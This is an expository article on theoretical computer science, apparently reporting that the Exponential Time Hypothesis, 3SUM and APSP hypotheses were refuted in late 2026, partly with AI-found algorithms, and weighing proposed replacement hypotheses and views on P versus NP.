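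With n = 2^32 numbers, the formula has about 2^64 variables. By the table above, which errs in the new algorithm's favor, the new exponent is 0.75 × 2^64, compared with 2^31 for the old method of splitting the numbers into two halves. The gap widens as n grows, since n^2 log log n / √(log n) increases much faster than n/2.

For the Traveling Salesman problem the excess is smaller, but still too large for the new bound to give a faster algorithm. A formula can describe a tour by naming the city at each of n positions. Each name takes about log n bits, so this needs n log n variables, plus more to add up the distances. With n log n variables, the new bound has an exponent of about n √(log n) log log n. That is better than the exponent n log n from trying every order of the cities, but worse than the exponent n known since the 1960s.

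*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same difficulty for network problems whose solution must be connected. A natural formula gives each node a pointer to a neighbour, so that following the pointers leads to a common root. Each pointer takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables, and the new bounds are no longer subexponential in n.

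Some problems can be written as SAT with few enough variables, but the clauses are too long for the new theorem. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) discusses k × k Clique, where the nodes of a network form k rows of k, and the task is to choose one node from each row so that all the chosen nodes are joined to each other. There are k^k choices, which is 2^(k log k). Naming the chosen nodes takes only about k log k variables, so a subexponential SAT algorithm would beat trying every choice if it could handle the clauses. But each clause that forbids choosing two unjoined nodes must include every bit of both names, so its length grows with k, while the new theorem covers clauses of a fixed length. Splitting the clauses into short ones adds too many variables.

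Independent Set and Vertex Cover now have subexponential algorithms too, because their reductions keep the number of variables proportional to n after sparsification. These algorithms also become faster than the older ones only at absurdly large input sizes. A commenter on Fortnow's post suggested calling the problems the new algorithms apply to "eNP", for "easy NP".

Subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT, if we got them through reductions. Suppose a reduction turns a problem of size n into a 3-SAT formula with N = n^2 variables. A subexponential algorithm for the problem must run in time 2^(o(n)), and since n = √N, we would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(√N)). If the reduction produces n^3 variables, the requirement becomes 2^(o(N^(1/3))), and with n^10 variables it becomes 2^(o(N^(1/10))).

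There is no largest power at which this stops, because solutions to an NP problem may take n^10 or n^100 steps to check, and the standard reduction makes a formula that describes the whole check. To cover every case by this route, an algorithm has to run in time 2^(N^(o(1))), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of N. Such an algorithm would also be enough, because if N is n^c for some fixed c, then N^(o(1)) is still n^(o(1)), and the running time stays subexponential in n.

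The new exponents are far from this, since they stay above N^0.99 for large N. A quadratic reduction turns N^0.99 into n^1.98, which is worse than the exponent n of exhaustive search.

### What the refutation changes about P versus NP

A proof of ETH would also have proved P ≠ NP, and the refutation rules out that approach. Not much was lost, because nobody had any idea how to prove ETH. The refutation doesn't suggest that P = NP either, since the new algorithms are much closer to exponential time than to polynomial time.

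A faster satisfiability algorithm can sometimes help prove that other problems are hard, as in Williams's 2010 result on ACC circuits. But that result concerned NEXP, a much larger class than NP, so even a similar success with the new algorithms might do little to settle P versus NP.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote on 24 November that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Someone who had given P ≠ NP 97% and ETH 90%, and then simply ruled out every possibility in which ETH is true, would have dropped to 70%, because P = NP would account for 3 of the remaining 10 percentage points. Aaronson evidently didn't update this way. An algorithm that barely beats exponential time is a reason to trust one's intuition about hardness a little less, and a drop of two points seems about right for that.

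The refutation didn't change Fortnow's view of P versus NP. On 7 October, after OpenAI had released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP any closer. On 4 November, nine days after the refutation, he wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still believed that P versus NP needed new techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own.

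He set out his position at length on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and he would be happy to be wrong about either. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of reasonable size, and we don't even understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to get to the moon.

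In the same post he separated the formal question from the practical one. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P could differ from NP while solvers and neural networks do well on the problems people care about. The refutation of ETH is a small example of the first case, since it is a theorem about running time that doesn't provide a useful program.

### Why Aaronson expects a proof

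By 25 November Aaronson had come to expect the opposite. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He was reacting to three lower bounds (proofs that no method of a certain kind can be fast) from the preceding two days. The post doesn't mention ETH.

- On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant had proposed in the 1970s.
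- On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. It already had an algorithm that takes about n^2.25 steps for two n × n matrices, and the new proof shows that none can have a smaller exponent.
- The same evening it published matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A circuit for N values needs about N √(log N) linear gates.

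The first result is about the permanent of a matrix, which has almost the same formula as the determinant. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for the permanent. Anthropic proved that an algebraic circuit, which can only add and multiply, needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, for some constant c > 0. This bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), and it eventually exceeds every polynomial because the exponent grows with n. OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

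A lower bound like the one for matrix multiplication bears on P versus NP in a way that the refutation of ETH does not, because a proof of P ≠ NP would also have to be a lower bound, while the refutation is an algorithm. Aaronson had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Gasarch was just as surprised. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he recalled that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove the exponent 2.25 optimal. He had thought that either someone would improve it or a long time without improvement would make him suspect it was optimal.

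Aaronson also had a technical reason for hope. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization, a construction that makes something differ from every small circuit in turn. He thinks this should let the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, a 1990s theorem showing that a large class of arguments is unlikely to prove strong lower bounds for ordinary circuits. He said he couldn't yet explain how they get around a second barrier, the algebraic version of relativization.

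Fortnow had already given the main objection on 24 November, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). He called the theorem the most important result in the field that year but pointed out that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, it is easy to test whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs anything but zero, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is very unlikely to be zero at a random point. For an ordinary circuit made of ANDs and ORs, the same test is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. So VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, which is weaker than the statement that NP problems need large circuits.

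The same objection applies to the other two results, which concern arithmetic circuits and circuits of linear gates. An ordinary program can read the individual bits of a number and choose its next step based on them, but none of the three proofs covers programs that do this. Fortnow concluded that P versus NP remained "far out of reach for man or machine".

A reader named Patrick challenged this confidence in a comment under the 3 December post. He argued that AI might soon do several centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow's prediction implied that people wouldn't settle the question in several centuries either. He gave the example of Kepler's conjecture that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the familiar pyramid of oranges. A proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, which must once have seemed hopeless, but mathematicians eventually found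 one using methods that didn't exist in Kepler's time.

Fortnow has the better argument about the published results, since nobody has shown how to carry any of them over to ordinary computation. His prediction for the rest of his lifetime is much harder to defend, because it depends on experts being able to tell which proofs are out of reach. In November, Gasarch and Aaronson had both misjudged that for matrix multiplication.

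## What becomes of the results that assumed the hypothesis?

The theorems that assumed ETH are still true, but they are no longer evidence for their conclusions. A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem needs exponential time" has a premise now known to be false, and its conclusion may be false too, or true for some other reason. Fortnow made this point on the blog Computational Complexity on 28 October. The effect on a particular lower bound depends mostly on the direction of the reductions.

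### Fortnow's examples

Under ETH, finding the largest clique in a graph with n nodes takes at least 2^(cn) time for some c > 0. That bound is now false. We can express whether the graph has a clique of a given size as a formula with one variable per node, a two-literal clause for each pair of non-adjacent nodes, and a circuit that counts the chosen nodes. Adding up n bits takes O(n) gates, so the formula has O(n) variables. It can have about n^2/2 clauses, but the exponent of the new running time depends only on the number of variables.

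Fortnow also gives a version in terms of the number of edges, m, with the bound 2^(c√m), which is false too. Suppose we remove nodes one at a time, always choosing one with the fewest remaining neighbours. That node never has more than √(2m) remaining neighbours. When we remove the first member of the largest clique, all the other members are still among its neighbours. We therefore only have to search the remaining neighbours of each node we remove. Each search covers at most √(2m) nodes and now takes time 2^(o(√m)).

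It is still open whether the lower bound for k-Clique holds when k is much smaller than n. ETH implies that no algorithm finds a clique of k nodes in time f(k) · n^(o(k)) for any function f. The proof splits a sparse 3-SAT formula into k groups of clauses, makes a node for each assignment that satisfies one group, and joins assignments that agree on the variables they share. A clique of k nodes then gives an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. A fast k-Clique algorithm would therefore give a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the proof does not give the converse. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that nobody knows how to get an f(k) · n^(o(k)) algorithm from the new results. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir found a faster k-Clique algorithm in November, but according to Brunner and colleagues it improves only the constant in the exponent.

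Orthogonal vectors is also open. For N vectors of length c log N, the best algorithm still takes time N^(2−1/O(log c)), which approaches N^2 as c grows. SETH was the usual reason for thinking that no algorithm could run in N^(2−e) time for a fixed e > 0 and every c. Another hypothesis can partly replace it. The reduction from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors works for clauses of any length and needs sparsification only to keep the vectors short. Brunner and colleagues point out that nobody has refuted the hypothesis that satisfiability with unlimited clause length takes about 2^n time, apart from factors polynomial in the number of clauses. If that is true, orthogonal vectors still needs about N^2 time for vectors somewhat longer than c log N.

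Chukhin instead concludes from the failed hypotheses that theorists need lower bounds that don't depend on unproven assumptions. His paper proves one for orthogonal vectors. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need at least N^(2−e) gates to solve the problem, for any fixed e above 0, once the vectors are longer than a certain power of log N. But real programs can do much more than such circuits. For unrestricted circuits with n input bits, nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a constant multiple of n gates.

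### What the refutation proves

The refutation gives new algorithms for problems that have reductions both to and from 3-SAT. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had tied a group of problems to 3-SAT, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* adds k-Set Cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with few sets of at most k items each. All of these problems belong to a class called SNP or to its variant that limits the size of the solution. Roughly, one can check a solution to an SNP problem by checking each small group of elements separately. A check that succeeds still succeeds after we delete some of the elements.

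This is why problems that require connected solutions fall outside the class. A path of three nodes is connected, but deleting the middle node disconnects it. Checking small groups of nodes cannot determine whether a solution is connected, so the 3-SAT result does not carry over to these problems, and their running times have not improved.

Bernardo Subercaseaux's slightly faster simulation of nondeterministic machines extends beyond SNP. It needs a tighter argument than the standard translation into a formula, which turns T steps of a multitape Turing machine into a circuit with about T log T gates, and hence a formula with about T log T variables. The new algorithm's exponent on this formula would be about T √(log T) log log T, which is worse than the exponent T from trying every guess.

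The refutation also gives an unconditional lower bound. Some problem in the class E^NP has no circuits of linear size, meaning that no constant multiple of n gates is enough to solve it on inputs of n bits. E^NP contains the problems that a machine can solve in time 2^(O(n)) with access to an NP oracle. *Local reductions* (Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, 2013) lists this lower bound among the results that would follow if ETH were false, and credits it to earlier work by Ryan Williams.

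The argument is by contradiction. Suppose every problem in E^NP has linear-size circuits, and take any nondeterministic computation of 2^n steps.

- Jahanjou and colleagues translate the computation into a 3-SAT formula whose length is 2^n times a power of n. A very simple circuit can output the ith clause of this formula, given i.
- An E^NP machine can find the formula's first satisfying setting. By the assumption, a circuit with O(n) gates can then output the value of any variable in that setting.
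- A nondeterministic machine can guess this small circuit. To check the guess, it must find out whether any i leads to a clause that the setting doesn't satisfy.
- That is a satisfiability question about a circuit with O(n) gates, which becomes a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables. The new algorithm answers it in time 2^(o(n)).

So a nondeterministic machine could do any 2^n-step computation in 2^(o(n)) steps. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, under which nondeterministic machines can solve more problems given more time.

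With the actual running time, the argument also rules out slightly larger circuits, with up to some small constant times n √(log n) / log log n gates. Much weaker algorithms would also have given lower bounds. Jahanjou and colleagues mention a later result that a deterministic 3-SAT algorithm running in time c^n, with c below 2^(1/10) (about 1.07), would give a lower bound of 3n gates for E^NP. *Computations with polynomial evaluation oracle* (2023) notes that even refuting NSETH would rule out linear-size series-parallel circuits, a restricted kind. E^NP is a far larger class than NP, so none of these results bears on P versus NP. This is still a rare case of a lower bound becoming unconditional because a hypothesis was false.

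### Gasarch's replacement

On 1 November, Gasarch suggested a weaker hypothesis on the blog Computational Complexity: for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). The new algorithm is consistent with this for every such c, because its exponent eventually exceeds n^c.

Brunner and colleagues prefer a stronger replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt. They proved that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−e)) for any fixed e above 0. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(√n) would refute this hypothesis but not Gasarch's, which could still be true with c = 0.4.

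The lower bound that such a hypothesis gives for another problem depends on how much the reduction from 3-SAT enlarges its input. For example, a reduction might turn a formula with s variables and clauses in total into an instance of size N = s^2. An algorithm that solved the other problem in time 2^(N^a) would then solve the formula in time 2^(s^(2a)). A hypothesis that rules out time 2^(s^0.9) for 3-SAT therefore rules out time 2^(N^0.45) for the other problem.

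| Hypothesis | Time ruled out for 3-SAT | Time ruled out after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| ETH (false) | 2^(o(s)) | 2^(o(√N)) |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 2^(s^(1−e)) for every e above 0 | 2^(N^(1/2−e)) for every e above 0 |
| Gasarch's, stated for s | 2^(s^c) for some c | 2^(N^(c/2)) for the same c |

For Planar 3-SAT, the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out a 2^(N^0.49)-time algorithm, so the known 2^(O(√N))-time algorithm remains close to the best possible. Gasarch's hypothesis with c = 0.4 would rule out only a 2^(N^0.2)-time algorithm. This would still imply that the problem is hard, but it would no longer explain why no one has improved on √N in the exponent.

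Gasarch stated his hypothesis in terms of n, the number of variables, but the table uses s. A 3-SAT formula can have about n^3 clauses, so a direct conversion would reduce c to c/3. The original sparsification lemma doesn't avoid this loss, because it produces up to 2^(en) formulas for a fixed e, and just listing them takes longer than 2^(n^0.99). *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) avoids the problem by stating its hypotheses in terms of s.

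The Satisfiability Hypothesis survives the conversion because the lemma also works when e shrinks as n grows. With e = n^(−d) for a small fixed d, the lemma gives 2^(O(n^(1−d))) formulas, each with O(n^(1+Cd)) clauses for some constant C. A small enough d brings both exponents as close to 1 as needed. Pasin Manurangsi used this argument for 3-SAT on 27 October, the day after the announcements. The next day, a group at UC San Diego extended it to every fixed clause length.

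Manurangsi needed the argument to repair his theorem about Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k nodes with as many edges between them as possible. Assuming ETH, he had proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c) of the best choice, for some constant c. The new version of his paper rules out a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−e)), for every e above 0, under the weaker hypothesis. The old factor equals 2^(log n / (log log n)^c), so the new theorem is only slightly weaker. Brunner and colleagues give a general rule for such repairs and apply it to a long list of problems. They contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

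There is also some evidence that the new techniques won't quickly refute the replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under Majdoddin's limit, grid algorithms like Anthropic's have an exponent of at least about m / log m. This exceeds m^0.99 for large m, so no grid algorithm can refute the hypothesis.

### Where a small loss matters

The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to separate exponents that differ by a factor of log n. This matters for k × k Clique, the problem of choosing one node from each row of a k × k grid so that every two chosen nodes are joined. ETH ruled out time 2^(o(k log k)) for this problem, but under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues can rule out only 2^(k^(1−e)). An algorithm with time 2^(O(k)) would give a satisfiability algorithm with time 2^(O(s/log s)), which the hypothesis allows.

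Szeider therefore proposed the old bound for k × k Clique as a separate hypothesis. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, this hypothesis recovers several of the lost bounds, including the one that rules out f(k) · n^(o(k)) time for k-Clique. OpenAI's method of combining tables gives a faster algorithm when very few pairs of rows contain nodes that aren't joined, but nobody has extended it to all grids.

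Molter instead starts from FPT ≠ W[1], the basic assumption of parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on some feature k of the input, such as the size of the solution. FPT contains the problems with an algorithm that runs in time f(k) · n^c, where f is computable and c doesn't grow with k. W[1] contains the problems that reduce to k-Clique in a way that preserves such running times, so FPT ≠ W[1] means that k-Clique has no such algorithm.

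The refutation removes one reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implied, but does not disprove it. The new algorithms do show that FPT equals M[1], a class inside W[1], because FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH that they refute. A proof that M[1] equals W[1] would therefore show that FPT equals W[1].

The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] can replace ETH in some surprising places. For example, it implies that satisfiability with unlimited clause length has no subexponential algorithm, even though 3-SAT has one. As with k × k Clique, long clauses keep the number of variables small, and a formula with k log n variables can express the problem of finding k mutually adjacent nodes among n. Suppose satisfiability with unlimited clause length had an algorithm whose exponent was a vanishing fraction of the number of variables. On graphs large enough for that fraction to fall below 1/k,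 the exponent would be at most log n, so the exponential factor in the running time would be at most n. On smaller graphs, that factor would depend only on k. This would put k-Clique in FPT, contradicting the assumption. The argument requires that one can compute where the fraction drops below 1/k, a condition that ordinary uses of ETH didn't need.

Molter credits this example to earlier work by Cai and Juedes and proves seven more bounds for problems on graphs and sets. Six have the same exponent as the old ETH bounds, apart from the computability condition. The seventh, for colouring a graph with a small vertex cover, is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

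### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses also failed in October 2026, earlier in the month than ETH. Claude found an algorithm that lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and for APSP to 2.9995. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

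Both problems reduce to counting how many elements certain pairs of sets have in common. The sets come in two lists of N, and their elements are drawn from D possible ones. If there are N^2/√D wanted pairs, checking them one at a time takes about N^2 √D steps. When D is small enough, matrix multiplication finds the answers for all N^2 pairs in N^(2+o(1)) steps. Claude's algorithm runs a recursive matrix multiplication but skips any branch that contributes to no wanted pair. If D is at most N^(1/18), it takes O(N^2 / D^0.063) steps, which is fewer than the N^2 total pairs.

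The new algorithm also speeds up problems equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, such as finding the minimum-weight series of edits that turns one labelled tree into another. The improvement doesn't carry over to problems that are only known to be at least as hard, such as deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. Researchers had used 3SUM to argue that this problem needs about n^2 time, and that question is now open.

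The saving is tiny. With a million numbers, n^2 is about 1.01 times n^1.9992, and it is twice as large only when n reaches 2^1250, or about 10^376. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also say that the constants are enormous and that the algorithms may be impractical in their current form.

### Will the new thresholds last?

In the same post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch also suggested conjecturing that no algorithm solves 3SUM in time O(n^(1.5−e)) for any fixed e above 0, and making a similar conjecture for shortest paths with exponent 2.5. He added that the first conjecture would last only until an AI found an algorithm with exponent 1.499999.

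He gave no reason for choosing these numbers. The exponent 1.5 has one independent source. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a result that a machine can check a suitable proof of the answer to 3SUM, whether yes or no, in about n^1.5 steps. But a threshold of 1.5 explains much less than the old one did. When the conjectured exponent was 2 and the best algorithm took n^2 steps, a reduction from 3SUM explained why nobody had found a faster one. The gap between 1.5 and 1.9992 is large, so a researcher with an n^2 algorithm for a 3SUM-hard problem can't tell from the new conjecture whether to keep looking for a faster one.

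Later events give some support to his worry about AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed the k-SUM hypothesis for k ≥ 4, which is about finding k numbers that add up to zero, among those their method didn't affect. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had refuted it for every odd k in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. For k = 5, the exponent fell from 3 to slightly below 3. They found this while simplifying the 3SUM algorithm, where they replaced matrix multiplication with a method based on adding and subtracting over subsets. The hypothesis is still open for even k.

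Another pair of hypotheses was refuted the same month. Max-k-SAT is the problem of finding an assignment to n variables that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Theorists had conjectured that for k ≥ 3 no algorithm solves it in time 2^((1−ε)n) for any constant ε > 0. The refutation of ETH gives a subexponential algorithm when the number of clauses is proportional to n, but not in general. The known reductions to 3-SAT add at least one variable per clause, there may be about n^k clauses, and Max-k-SAT has no sparsification lemma to reduce that number.

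Alman, Li and colleagues (2026) solved the general case another way in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, with a result that ChatGPT 6 Pro found. Their algorithm speeds up the search for hypercliques, the equivalent of cliques in graphs where each edge joins more than two nodes, and Max-k-SAT reduces to that search. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) also disproves the hyperclique hypothesis. Ryan Williams, who co-wrote the Max-k-SAT result, helped propose that hypothesis in 2018.

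The evidence for that hypothesis included a theorem as well as failed attempts to refute it. Williams and his co-authors had proved that the standard way of speeding up matrix multiplication can't work for hypercliques. The method writes the desired sum as a shorter sum of products of simple expressions, and for hypercliques no shorter sum exists. The new algorithm gets around the theorem by multiplying in several layers, so that the factors can themselves contain products. Majdoddin's limit, which shows that grid algorithms can't refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is evidence of the same kind, and a new algorithm could get around it in the same way.

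If a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n^0.9) appeared, Brunner and colleagues plan to fall back on the claim that some positive power of the input length must remain in the exponent, which is essentially Gasarch's hypothesis. If that failed too, theorists could ask whether satisfiability requires time 2^((log L)^c) for some c, where L is the length of the formula. This is still more than polynomial if c is above 1. Each weaker hypothesis is less likely to be refuted, but lower bounds that rest on it rule out fewer algorithms.

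### The case for good news

Gasarch ended his list of replacements by suggesting that we could see the results as good news, because so many problems now have faster algorithms. He then added "Yeah(?)". The question mark is fair, because nobody can use the speed-ups and theorists lost an explanation for many of their best running times.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result "a great success for fine-grained complexity", because the field's main work was always the reductions, which remain correct whether the problems are hard or easy. A reduction from problem A to problem B gives a fast algorithm for A once someone finds one for B. For years researchers had used these reductions mostly to argue that problems were hard, but in October they served to extend one algorithm to dozens of problems in a single paper.

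This argument is more convincing for 3SUM and shortest paths than for ETH. Many ETH-based reductions go only from 3-SAT to the other problem, so they don't turn a faster 3-SAT algorithm into a faster algorithm for that problem. ETH's failure does imply the circuit lower bound for E^NP, and it gives researchers a reason to check which results needed such a strong assumption.

Gasarch has had to do some of that checking himself. He had just published a textbook on lower bounds with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi. In the Computational Complexity dialogue *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), Fortnow tells him that three of its chapters, those on ETH, 3SUM and shortest paths, are obsolete. A commenter replied that the book just needed a second edition. By the end of the month, Demaine had begun revising the ETH chapter by co-writing *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, which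 keeps the old reductions and slightly lowers the exponents.
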